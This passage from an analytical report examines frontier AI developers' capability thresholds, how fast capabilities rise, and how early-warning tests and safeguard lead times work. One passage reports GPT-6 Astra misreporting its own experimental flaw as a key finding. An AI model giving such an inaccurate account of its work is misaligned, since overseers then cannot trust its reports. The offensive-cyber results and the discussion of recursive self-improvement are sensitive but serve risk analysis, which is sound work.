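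| Google DeepMind | Acceleration (Critical) | No test | Has already made AI progress substantially faster than historical rates |
| Google DeepMind | Automation (Critical) | Does all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at a comparable cost | No test |
| Anthropic | Automated research and development | Replaces all its research scientists and engineers, at a cost within a factor of five; this alone is enough | Or doubles the rate of progress, with automation a plausible major cause |

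By design, a model crosses Google's acceleration threshold only after staff have used it and progress has sped up, so the threshold is reached late. OpenAI calls its own speed test a lagging indicator, and its leading indicator is a superhuman AI researcher. Anthropic can count either an expected or an observed doubling in the rate of progress, so a good forecast would let it act earlier.

Anthropic has rewritten its definition several times. Its 2023 policy had a threshold for autonomous replication, roughly a model's ability to copy itself and keep itself running. In October 2024 the company reduced this to a checkpoint for further testing and added a threshold for AI research. Version 2.1 then split the new threshold in two. A model would reach AI R&D-4 when it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher, and AI R&D-5 when it could dramatically accelerate "effective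 scaling", the growth of effective compute.

Anthropic quantified AI R&D-5 by multiplying three estimates of yearly growth between 2018 and 2024. Computation for training frontier models had grown about 4.2 times a year, better algorithms contributed another factor of 2.8, and improvements after the main training a further factor of 3. Together these give about 35 times a year. Two years of progress in one year would therefore mean growth of 35 × 35, or 1,225 times, which Anthropic rounded to about 1,000. The figure for improvements after training was an informal estimate. If it had been 2 instead of 3, the threshold before rounding would have fallen by more than half, to about 550.

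In February 2026, Anthropic completely rewrote the policy as version 3.0. In April, version 3.1 changed how the company put the threshold into practice. Anthropic called that revision mostly a clarification, but said that some changes to this threshold were substantive and brought it closer to the original intent. Version 3.4 revised the threshold again in July.

To meet the current speed test, AI's overall capabilities must improve at double the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and at double the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than more staff or chips, caused much of the doubling, so that the trend would lead to still faster progress.

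Anthropic illustrates the doubling with a baseline in which computation triples each year and algorithms become three times as efficient, so effective compute grows by a factor of 9 each year. Because growth compounds, a developer that fits two years' progress into one multiplies its effective compute by 9 × 9, or 81, not 18. In general, if effective compute normally grows by a factor *g* each year, doubling the rate makes the factor *g*². The 9 is only an example, not Anthropic's estimate of the true rate. The company also warns that doubling researchers' productivity doesn't necessarily double the rate of progress.

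On the same illustrative baseline, OpenAI's fivefold speed would correspond to a factor of 9⁵, or about 59,000, a year. OpenAI doesn't measure progress this way, and a few months at that pace would meet its test. Still, on speed alone, a model would have to accelerate research far more to reach OpenAI's Critical level than to reach Anthropic's threshold.

Under the July revision, a model does not cross the threshold if AI is doing much of the research but overall progress is no faster than before. Suppose effective compute used to grow ninefold a year but would now grow only threefold without AI's help, perhaps because chips have become scarce or easy ideas have run out. If AI's help keeps growth at ninefold, it has doubled the rate of progress, because ninefold growth would otherwise take two years (3 × 3 = 9). The model still has not crossed the threshold, because the overall pace is no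 faster than the best earlier one.

Anthropic's reason is that the threshold should catch the start of "dramatic recursive self-improvement", in which better models build still better ones faster and faster. If a slowdown elsewhere keeps cancelling out AI's contribution, there is strong reason to expect a steady pace. That makes sense for a threshold about speed, since a steady pace gives developers as much time as before to prepare. But the balance may not last. If the other sources of progress recovered to 9 times in this example and AI still contributed its factor of 3, growth would jump to 27 times a year without any change in the model.

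A company in this position would also depend heavily on AI for its research, and its staff might understand less of the work. Version 2.1 addressed this with the AI R&D-4 threshold, for which Anthropic promised to explain how it had reduced the risk from models with misaligned goals. Version 3.4 omits that threshold, but its threshold for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings covers much the same danger. Anthropic acknowledges that the automated-research threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize" and that earlier or more easily measured thresholds might be sensible.

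### Risks that developers moved or dropped

According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company now addresses persuasion risks through its rules for model behaviour, limits on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations into influence operations. The commentary *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* objected that OpenAI was downgrading and excluding key risk areas. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* agreed with dropping persuasion from the framework but expressed some concern about manipulation and deception.

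OpenAI's fifth criterion offers a possible justification, since opinions usually change gradually and other people can respond. Google, by contrast, keeps an exploratory Critical level for models that can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, resulting in severe harm. It recommends against more expensive security because this harm would develop slowly and society could defend itself. OpenAI returned to the subject in May 2026, listing harmful manipulation in its Frontier Governance Framework without setting detailed tiers. It argued that monitoring after release usually works better than testing beforehand.

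OpenAI made nuclear and radiological weapons a Research Category in the same revision that removed persuasion. It has since explained that much of the necessary knowledge is classified, that builders would need fissile material and special equipment, and that nobody can study the risk fully outside a classified setting. Anthropic's version 2.1 also covered these weapons, but the thresholds in version 3.4 mention only chemical and biological ones. Anthropic gives no reason in the changelog. The automated-research threshold lists weapons development and energy among the fields where fast progress could threaten international security, but for now Anthropic evaluates only AI research.

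Anthropic never had a formal threshold for cyber operations. Version 2.1 of its Responsible Scaling Policy listed them among the capabilities that needed investigation, and Anthropic promised to consult experts and test its models. The company left open whether stronger safeguards would be necessary, partly because defenders could use the same capabilities.

### Vague thresholds and precise ones

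Critics object that much of this wording is too vague to bind anyone. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that OpenAI's High threshold in biology could mean enabling 0.01% of novices to create a threat, or all of them. In cybersecurity, the word "automating" leaves out a model that helps human attackers enormously without replacing them. A company that wants to release a model can therefore move the threshold without editing the document, by choosing the more convenient reading.

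Developers reply that precise rules go out of date, and Anthropic's experience supports this. Its 2023 policy included figures such as 1% of compute for elicitation and a sixfold buffer between current models and a threshold. Anthropic removed both in October 2024 because new research had made specific methods obsolete and the science could not justify an exact buffer. Its most accurate tests also changed too often for the board to approve them in advance. Precision can also create a security problem. Anthropic planned to show government AI safety institutes a more detailed list of worrying CBRN capabilities, but treated the list as sensitive.

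This is a good reason to leave test scores out of a threshold. Under a benchmark-based framework such as xAI's or Magic's, anyone can check whether a model has reached the stated score, but the score may stop reflecting the danger as models and tests change. It is a weaker defence of the ambiguities the critics found, because OpenAI could say what share of novices it has in mind, and that figure would mean the same thing in five years, whichever tests the company used.

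Developers can also change precise thresholds, but outsiders can see the change. Anthropic's speed test includes a number, and the changelog records the July decision about a constant pace, so a reader can work out which cases no longer count and dispute the reasoning.

Late in 2026, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and OpenAI argued in *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, with proof of sufficient safeguards at successive capability thresholds. They proposed a more general measure of capability, perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options, so lower is better. Perplexity is easy to compute but, like training compute, it doesn't correspond to any particular harm.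 The education technologist Stephen Downes, in a 2026 commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, dismissed the proposal as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

How much vagueness matters depends on who interprets the threshold. In version 3.4, Anthropic admits that flexible standards may leave developers disagreeing about what counts as a good assessment. It thinks the best solution is probably for third parties to judge whether each developer's case for safety is adequate. For now, Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision about its models. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve when the case for safety depends heavily on the risks that other developers' models already pose.

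## How suddenly AI capabilities rise

Premise 2 in the argument for early safeguards is that models can cross a dangerous level faster than developers can build adequate protection. People who defend it often say that AI capabilities rise suddenly, and they can mean at least four things by that:

- A trend break is a real change of pace. Progress speeds up, and forecasts from earlier years turn out too low.
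- A line crossing happens when progress is smooth but fast, and models pass an important level between one test and the next.
- An unlocked gain comes after training, when someone gives a finished model better tools, better instructions or more time to think.
- A scoring effect is an apparent jump. The model improves gradually, but the test gives credit only for complete success.

The argument for preparing safeguards early requires only that AI models cross capability thresholds quickly, which can happen even if overall progress looks smooth. Test results are strong evidence of fast crossings in cybersecurity and fairly good evidence of them in software generally. There is also reasonable evidence of one break in the trend of AI progress, in 2024. Models have improved less abruptly at practical work than on tests, which is the best reason to doubt that dangerous abilities will arrive as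 fast as the tests suggest.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers first debated sudden gains as a matter of model size. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. The GPT-3 models scored close to zero on three-digit addition until they reached 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), then improved sharply. On a broad multiple-choice exam, models with up to about 10 billion parameters did no better than guessing, while some with 70 billion or more did much better. If dangerous abilities emerged this way, a developer could train a somewhat larger model and find without warning that it could help make a weapon.

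Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo, at Stanford, replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that most of these leaps came from how the tasks were scored. Suppose, for example, that a task has ten steps and a model gets each one right with probability *p*, independently of the other steps. The probability of completing the whole task is then *p*¹⁰.

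| Chance of getting each step right | Average steps right out of ten | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 70% | 7 | 3% |
| 80% | 8 | 11% |
| 90% | 9 | 35% |
| 95% | 9.5 | 60% |
| 99% | 9.9 | 90% |

If a model's success rate per step on a ten-step task rises from 50% to 70%, its score on a test that counts only finished tasks barely changes. But a rise from 80% to 95% per step takes that score from 11% to 60%. On a test that gave a point for each successful step, the same improvement would raise the average score from 8 to 9.5.

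Schaeffer and colleagues checked this explanation in several ways. When they gave GPT-3 models partial credit on arithmetic, based on how many digits were wrong, the sharp leap became a smooth curve. When they used more questions, they found that the small models had been doing slightly better than chance all along. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests from which many of the examples came, over 92% of the apparent cases of emergence involved just two scoring rules. One required an exact match, and the other gave credit only if the model ranked the right option first. They also produced similar leaps in image-processing networks, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a harsh enough score.

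Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated this, noting that exact-match scores could hide gradual progress. On several tasks, they found that a finer measure was already improving while the ordinary score stayed near zero. The jump in completed tasks is still real, because a sum with one wrong digit is wrong, and an intruder who completes nine of the ten steps needed to reach a database doesn't get the data. If harm also requires every step, the all-or-nothing score is the one that matters for safety. Partial credit is useful because it might help a developer see the jump coming.

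Whether a rise looks gradual also depends on what one measures. In the toy example, per-step accuracy rises only 15 percentage points, from 80% to 95%, but errors fall fourfold, from one step in five to one in twenty, which is a large improvement by most engineering standards.

Later studies haven't proved either side completely right, but some leaps are more than scoring effects. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Zhengxiao Du and colleagues compared models by their loss, the logarithm of perplexity, which measures how badly they predict text. On some tests, scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell below a certain value and then began to rise, even when the scoring gave partial credit. Researchers at Anthropic had earlier found that, within a short stretch of training, small models acquired an internal mechanism for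 continuing repeated patterns.

Researchers can sometimes predict when a particular ability will appear. In 2023 OpenAI used models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computation to estimate GPT-4's success rate on a set of programming problems, and the estimate was close. But it also reported that larger models had been doing worse on one reasoning test until GPT-4 reversed the trend. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Charlie Snell and colleagues showed that extra training on a task can make the ability appear in smaller models than it otherwise would. In some cases this let them predict when it would appear in models trained with up to four times as much computation.

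All of these studies plotted ability against model size, computation or loss, but premise 2 is about calendar time. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated in 2024 that the computation used to train frontier models was growing four- to fivefold a year. At that rate, it grows tenfold in about a year and a half. An improvement that looks gradual on a graph of that tenfold increase could still be too fast for a company that needs two years to secure its model weights.

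### How fast the overall trend is

The most widely cited measure of AI progress comes from METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page METR updates as it tests new models. METR pays skilled people to do more than a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then has an AI agent attempt each task six times and fits a curve relating the time a task takes people to the agent's chance of success. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. A two-hour horizon means that the agent succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours, though the agent usually finishes much faster.

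This measure has grown from about 2 seconds in 2019 to roughly 17 hours in April 2026, according to a summary by Globaia. That is about fifteen doublings in seven years. In its January 2026 update, METR (2026) put the average doubling time since 2019 at 196 days, so the horizon grows about 3.6-fold each year. METR's original set of tasks gave a shorter doubling time of 165 days for models released since 2023. METR fitted several kinds of curve to results up to March 2025 and found that steady exponential growth matched them far better than a straight line or a curve that shoots up towards infinity.

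AI models can cross a severe-risk threshold through steady exponential growth, with no break in the trend. If a dangerous project takes an expert 40 hours, models with a 10-hour time horizon are two doublings away, or about 13 months at the long-run pace.

The recent readings are very uncertain, however. The newsletter Understanding AI notes that METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, runs from 5 to 66 hours. The top is 13 times the bottom, a gap equal to about two years of progress at the long-run pace. The interval is this wide because METR has too few difficult tasks. To find a model's limit, it needs tasks that the model fails, and Opus 4.6 could do some of the hardest ones in the set. METR now warns that readings above 16 hours are unreliable. The last model it added was Claude Mythos Preview, in May 2026, so its page doesn't cover the strongest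 models of the autumn, and the newest points can't show whether the trend has changed again.

Epoch AI has looked for trend breaks more directly. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale by estimating each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability. The best score on the index grew almost twice as fast in the last two years as in the two before, and Epoch AI dates the change to April 2024. It found a smaller acceleration of 40% in METR's time horizons, starting in October 2024. Epoch AI separately fitted different curves to four measures of capability and checked how well each curve predicted results left out of the fitting. For three of the four measures, it found strong evidence that progress since 2023 had not followed a single straight line.

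The most likely cause of the acceleration is reasoning models, which developers train with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released the first of these, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. Since then the top of the index has risen by 14 points a year, while models without this training have improved by 6, according to Epoch AI. The estimated break in the index comes five months before o1-preview, but the estimate is based on fitting a single sharp breakpoint, and Epoch AI acknowledges that a real acceleration might be more gradual.

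This finding has two limitations. A point on the index, like a point of IQ, has no natural meaning, so "twice as fast" depends partly on how the scale was built. The index and the time horizons also rely heavily on tasks that a computer can grade, and reinforcement learning works best on those tasks. Progress on both measures could therefore speed up without a similar speed-up in abilities that are harder to grade, such as judging whether an experiment has gone wrong.

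Progress on this scale since 2024 looks fast and fairly steady. In September 2024, o1-mini scored about 137, and two years at 14 points a year would bring the best score to 165. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166.

A second break may now be under way inside the companies. In an assessment published on 5 November 2026, METR estimated that the pace of progress at Anthropic had about doubled. Globaia notes that the estimate includes unreleased models, and that METR thought the public had to rely on its judgment much more than would be ideal. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is also set at a doubling of pace, though it has further conditions. If METR is right, forecasts based on public models are already out of date for at least one developer.

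Some of the best trend data on dangerous abilities come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete without help was doubling roughly every eight months. In early 2024, models succeeded at about a tenth of the tasks AISI rated apprentice level. By late 2025 they succeeded at half, and AISI had tested the first model that could do some tasks meant for people with more than ten years' experience. This doubling time is longer than METR's, but at this rate models still go in under two years from mostly failing at a class of attack to often succeeding at it.

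### Jumps between neighbouring models

Developers train and release models one at a time, so capabilities rise in steps even when the overall trend is smooth. Some steps in cybersecurity have been very large. OpenAI's capture-the-flag scores rose from 27% with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November.

A capture-the-flag exercise is all-or-nothing, because the model either finds the hidden piece of text or doesn't. Part of the rise from 27% to 76% might therefore be a scoring effect. As a rough illustration, if every exercise had ten independent steps, a score of 27% would mean getting about 88% of steps right, and a score of 76% about 97%. That change would look modest on a graph, even though the model would be making about a quarter as many mistakes. Part of the rise may also have come from compaction, a technique GPT-5.1-Codex-Max used to summarise its earlier work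 so it could continue for longer than its memory would otherwise allow.

This change hardly showed up in general measures of capability. METR estimated a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5 and about 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. A developer that followed only the general trend would have seen a small improvement during the three months when the score on practice break-ins nearly tripled.

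Capabilities rose more sharply with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. In one of Anthropic's tests, models tried to turn flaws in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. Claude Opus 4.6, then two months old, had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. Anthropic said the skill came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently, not from training specifically for it.

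AISI tested the two models on a simulated company network that required 32 steps to take over completely. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps and never finished. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and finished in three of its ten attempts. Much as in the toy example, the average number of steps rose by about two fifths, while complete takeovers went from none to three. Someone who had followed the step counts would have been less surprised, but a company with a similar network would have gone from safe to vulnerable within one generation of models.

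The effects soon reached widely used software. In June 2026, 21 notable organisations disclosed around 1,500 serious vulnerabilities, more than 3.5 times the highest monthly figure before Mythos Preview, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The number depends on both how many people were searching and how good their tools were, and Anthropic had given the model to software companies and other defenders for this purpose. Still, an attacker with the same model could have found many of these flaws.

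A similar contrast appeared between two OpenAI models later that year. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 162 on Epoch's index and GPT-6 Astra scored 166, a difference of about three and a half months of progress at the recent pace. OpenAI reported a rise from 65.7% to 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate a computer. Yet GPT-5.6 Sol failed all twelve tests on AISI's hardest cyber range, while GPT-6 Astra completed eleven (EconoTimes, *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests*, 2026).

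Averaging explains how both results can be true. If a hundred abilities each appeared overnight, but on different dates, an index that averaged them would still climb steadily, one point at a time. A smooth index is therefore weak evidence that a particular dangerous ability will arrive gradually. It is better evidence of how fast capabilities are rising overall, and so of how many abilities are likely to change in a given year.

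Large jumps also occur outside cybersecurity. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that in six months the best models went from struggling to beat the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at the basic difficulty. One user's impression illustrates how a small improvement can cross a capability threshold. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) thought that two models from late 2025, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, were only incrementally better than earlier models, but in a way that "tips across an invisible capability line", making many harder coding problems solvable.

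These cases are enough to establish premise 2, which is only that jumps of this size can happen within two to six months. They don't show how often dangerous abilities will arrive this way, because they aren't a random sample. People seldom write about tests on which scores didn't jump.

### Gains unlocked after training

A model can also improve without new training. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022), Takeshi Kojima and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" to a set of arithmetic questions, and a GPT-3 model's accuracy rose from 18% to 79%. The model already had this ability when its training ended, but anyone who tested it with the questions alone would have missed most of it.

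Tom Davidson and colleagues reviewed a range of such methods in *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining* (2023), including better prompts, access to tools such as a web browser, and software that lets a model plan and check its own work. For each method, they estimated how much more training computation a developer would have needed to get the same improvement. Most methods matched the effect of a more than fivefold increase in training computation, and some more than twentyfold, although the benefits were often limited to particular tasks. Training computation has been growing four- to fivefold a year, so a fivefold increase equals about a year of growth.

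The toy example shows why tools can matter so much. The model that gets 80% of steps right has an 11% chance of finishing all ten. If it can notice when a step has failed, for instance by running its code, and try that step once more, it fails the step only when both attempts fail, which happens 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). Each step then succeeds 96% of the time, and the chance of completing all ten rises to 66% without any change to the model itself.

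Changing settings can still unlock gains in much newer models. In 2026 OpenAI described how two settings improved GPT-5.6's scores on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games in which the player must work out the rules. One setting let the model keep its earlier reasoning instead of discarding it after each move, and the other turned on compaction. A customer could change both in minutes.

This kind of suddenness leaves the least time to react of the four, because nobody has to train or release anything. It can also happen after the developer has finished testing, or after a thief has copied the weights. But reasoning models now work step by step without being asked, and companies test them with tools and often with many attempts, so the next trick is less likely to add as much as Kojima's did. It is uncertain how much hidden ability a well-run test still misses, and the amount probably differs between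 tasks. For example, retrying often lets a model correct careless errors in code, but it can't supply biological knowledge the model lacks.

### Slower gains in practical work

The case against sudden gains is strongest outside benchmarks. In autumn 2026, Epoch AI gave six leading models eleven tasks from its own work, such as designing a graphic, planning a research project and drafting a short article, and graded the results by the standards it applies to staff. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the criteria on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) stress in *We tried to automate Epoch* that a task scored at 65% is still a failed task, because someone would have to check and repair the work.

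The models often failed because of poor judgment. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with too small a text budget for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented this as a key finding about those models instead of a flaw in its own design. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered graphic despite being given many examples of Epoch's clean ones. Models did better on well-defined tasks like coding and data analysis, which are also the tasks in most benchmarks.

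*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch graded six newer models in November and none met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index. So models with the same general score can differ greatly in practical usefulness. If the two rounds of grading are comparable, the best score rose from 65% to 82% in a month without any task meeting the employee standard.

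Epoch did see a model reach a usable standard on one practical task, making basic charts. Hong and colleagues dropped this task from the October test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. They expect more tasks to follow, one at a time, as quality reaches the level at which a person no longer has to fix the result. Practical work may therefore have its own thresholds, which models cross later than those on benchmarks because the required standard is higher.

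Coding agents' performance on OpenAI's own research is similarly uneven. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, measures how much the agents speed up the company's work. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents completed without human help an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. But between August and mid-October, the success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

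A doubling in seven months is fast, and it concerns real work rather than a benchmark. OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed what they gave the agents, so the figures don't isolate improvements in the models. The true gain was smaller if researchers learned to hand over easier jobs, and larger if they began handing over harder ones. The gap between 79% and 25% is harder to dismiss. It suggests that even when an agent does one part of a researcher's job well, it is hard to predict when it will do the rest.

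Other evaluations support this. Epoch has also built InnovationEval, a test of whether AI can automate AI research and development, and *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) summarises the early evidence as "No". Ethan Mollick, a management professor who tried Fable 5.2 before its release, thought it was close to matching most human experts at most intellectual work on a computer. But he also found that it fell well behind people on important parts of many tasks (Mollick, 2026, *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*). METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their scores drop substantially when a person judges the whole piece of work instead of a program checking the output.

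Some thresholds have also turned out to matter less than people expected. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) notes that the Turing test, which requires a machine to pass for a person in conversation, seemed out of reach for decades until machines suddenly passed it, and daily life mostly carried on. Companies, armies and criminal groups need time to find uses for a new ability and fit it into what they already do, so a sudden jump in a model's abilities may change the world much more slowly.

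Not all of this evidence applies directly to severe harm, because an attacker often needs less reliability than an employer. Epoch can't use an assistant whose work it must check and correct every time, but an attacker who tries to break into a computer system finds out at once whether the attempt worked and can try again if it didn't. If each attempt has a 25% chance of success and the attempts are independent, ten attempts give a 94% chance of at least one success. Mythos Preview's three complete takeovers in ten attempts would be enough for an attacker, though a poor record for an employee. In practice, the attempts aren't fully independent and a defender may notice the first few, so the real advantage is smaller than this calculation implies.

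In biology, retrying is much slower and more expensive, since a failed culture may waste weeks of work and materials. A biological attacker depends more on the kind of judgment that Epoch found lacking, and the trial with 153 novices suggested that high scores on written questions don't quickly turn into laboratory skill. A leap on a written biology test is therefore much weaker evidence of sudden danger than a leap on a cyber range, where the model has carried out most of the attack itself.

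## Whether an approaching threshold can be detected in time

A developer whose models can improve sharply from one release to the next needs some warning before they reach a threshold. Premise 3 is that tests can give this warning early enough. In biology, developers have been able to tell from tests that their models were getting close to a threshold, but not how close. Anthropic and OpenAI started work on safeguards before any test result required them, then switched them on when results were unclear. A developer can respond to unclear results this way only if the safeguards for the next threshold already exist.

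### How an early-warning evaluation works

Testers design an early-warning evaluation by working backwards from the harm. Anthropic described most of the stages in version 2.0 of its policy, from October 2024. For biological weapons they run roughly like this:

1. The developer starts from a threat model and identifies the step that the attacker can't manage without help.
2. Testers choose proxy tasks to stand in for that step. They can't ask anyone to make a weapon, so they use written plans, questions about laboratory protocols, or practical work with harmless materials.
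3. They elicit the model's best performance. An attacker might jailbreak the model or steal it, so testers use a version without refusal training and give it tools and expert prompts.
4. The developer sets an alarm level for each task, somewhat below the performance that would be dangerous.
5. Staff weigh the results, forecast how much scores will rise before the next round, and write a report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then judge whether the model is far enough below the threshold.

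Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 distinguishes rule-out tests from rule-in tests. Any dangerous model should pass a rule-out test, so failing is good evidence that a model is below the threshold, but passing proves little. A rule-in test is hard enough that passing is evidence of danger, and it usually requires a trial with human participants. One set of virology tasks served both purposes. A score below 50% ruled out the ASL-3 threshold, a score above 80% counted as evidence that the model had crossed it, and a score in between called for more testing.

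Most of Anthropic's tests were rule-out tests, which are quicker and cheaper to run. The first warning is therefore usually a model passing a test that earlier models failed.

### How much warning a developer needs

Suppose that models' ability at a dangerous task doubles every *d* months, the developer tests every *I* months, and safeguards take *L* months to build. In the worst case, a model passes the alarm level the day after a test. The developer finds out *I* months later and then needs *L* more months, so ability grows for *L* + *I* months before the safeguards are ready. It doubles (*L* + *I*)/*d* times in that period. For the safeguards to be ready by the time models reach the threshold, the developer must set the alarm so that:

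alarm level ≤ threshold ÷ 2^((*L* + *I*)/*d*)

The divisor is the warning margin, expressed as a ratio.

Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards suggest two values for *L*. Anthropic published a plan for them in October 2024 and activated them seven months later, in May 2025. But it had already written in its first policy, in September 2023, that it was "currently preparing these measures," which was 20 months before activation. Seven months is probably too short, because teams were already working on the safeguards when the plan came out. Twenty months may be too long, because for most of that time Anthropic had no test result that required it to hurry.

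With a doubling time of four months and a test every three months, safeguards that take seven months to build require a margin of 2^(10/4), or about 6. If they take twenty months, the margin is 2^(23/4), or about 54. Four months is a fast doubling time, so the table also includes two slower rates from METR and AISI.

| Doubling time | Margin if safeguards take 7 months | Margin if safeguards take 20 months |
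|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 6 | 54 |
| 6.5 months (METR's long-run rate, mostly for software tasks) | 3 | 12 |
| 8 months (AISI's estimate for cyber tasks) | 2.4 | 7 |

Halving the doubling time squares the margin. If progress at Anthropic has become twice as fast, as METR estimated in November 2026, and dangerous abilities have sped up equally, the 12 in the middle row would become about 135.

Suppose a dangerous project would take an expert 40 hours. With a margin of 6, the warning must come when models can do tasks that take an expert about seven hours. With a margin of 54, it must come at about 45 minutes, when the danger would still be nearly two years away. A developer would struggle to justify heavy spending on security from that result alone, so the sensible policy with such a large margin is to start building safeguards regardless of test results. OpenAI took roughly this approach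 in cybersecurity in December 2025, when it began planning as though each new model could reach its High threshold.

A margin based on the past trend can't protect against an unforeseen jump in capability, because the size of the next jump can't be predicted from the trend. Suppose the margin is a factor of six, and a model just below the alarm level has a successor that is eight times as able. At a four-month doubling time, an eightfold gain would normally take a year, so the jump removes a year of warning. The successor is already past the threshold when the developer first tests it, and the safeguards are still seven months away.

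Several other assumptions are just as fragile. The formula needs a scale on which "twice as able" means something. Task length works, but a percentage test score doesn't, because a score of 60% can't double. On AISI's simulated company network, complete takeovers rose from none in ten attempts to three, and an increase from zero can't be expressed as a ratio. The formula also assumes that tests reveal a model's full ability, that the developer knows where on the scale the danger begins, and that testing takes no time. Anthropic allowed about a month for testing and the decision, which would raise the margin from 5.7 to 6.7.

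Finally, the formula assumes that the developer keeps training better models while it builds safeguards. If it instead stops training when a test raises the alarm, ability grows only during the three months between tests. With a four-month doubling time, the margin then falls to 2^(3/4), or about 1.7, however long the safeguards take. A developer that will stop can therefore use much cruder tests.

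### From a sixfold buffer to alert thresholds

Anthropic's first policy set a small safety margin, with tests designed to trigger a warning at a level six times below the threshold. The company promised to test after every fourfold increase during training, and every three months to catch improvements made afterwards. The margin was larger than the testing interval so that training could continue while testers worked. Anthropic also promised to pause training if the tests triggered a warning before the next safeguards were ready. If a model had already passed the threshold, the company would immediately lock down access to the weights, and its leaders would consider deleting them.

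The sixfold buffer in this policy is unrelated to the six in the table. Anthropic measured the buffer in effective compute, and nobody knows how much more dangerous a model becomes when effective compute rises sixfold. At the 35-fold yearly growth that Anthropic later estimated for 2018 to 2024, a sixfold rise takes about six months. That is shorter than either estimate of how long ASL-3 took to build, so the buffer would have been too small without the pause.

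In October 2024 Anthropic dropped the fixed sixfold buffer. In one area of risk, it had not designed its tests to establish a buffer of that size, and its techniques could not predict one with any confidence. Staff had relied on observation and rough forecasts instead. Anthropic thought this posed minimal risk while capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but warned that it might need numerical predictions later.

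The same revision lengthened the regular testing interval from three months to six. Anthropic had finished one round three days late because staff wanted more time for elicitation, and it preferred good tests to rushed ones. If safeguards take seven months to build and the doubling time is four months, the longer interval raises the necessary margin from a factor of 5.7 to a factor of 9.5.

Google DeepMind uses alert thresholds, rather than a fixed buffer, to flag that a model may reach a Critical level before the next full assessment. These alerts cover the time between assessments but not the time needed to build safeguards, and Google may choose the specific safeguards only when a model reaches the level. The approach therefore works only if Google already has suitable safeguards or withholds the model until they are ready. Google can test more often or adjust the alert if progress is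 too fast for its safety buffer, but it gives no figure for the buffer.

Google can also raise the alert threshold after a model reaches it, if staff judge that the model is still far from the Critical level. Anthropic's first policy had a similar provision. This is reasonable when a test turns out to be easier than its designers thought. But a developer that keeps raising the threshold gets less warning each time, and outsiders can't easily tell whether it is correcting a mistake or making an excuse.

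### Trials with human participants

An uplift trial comes closest to measuring a misuse threshold directly, but such trials were rare until recently. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (July 2025) credited only Anthropic, out of seven developers, with running one. Experiments described as uplift trials also differ widely. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift study" as a main term because it doesn't specify the design, the quantity measured or the direction of the effect.

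Two early trials, a 2024 exercise with 15 teams and Anthropic's trial of Claude 3 with 30 experts, found no significant uplift, according to a comparison in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026).

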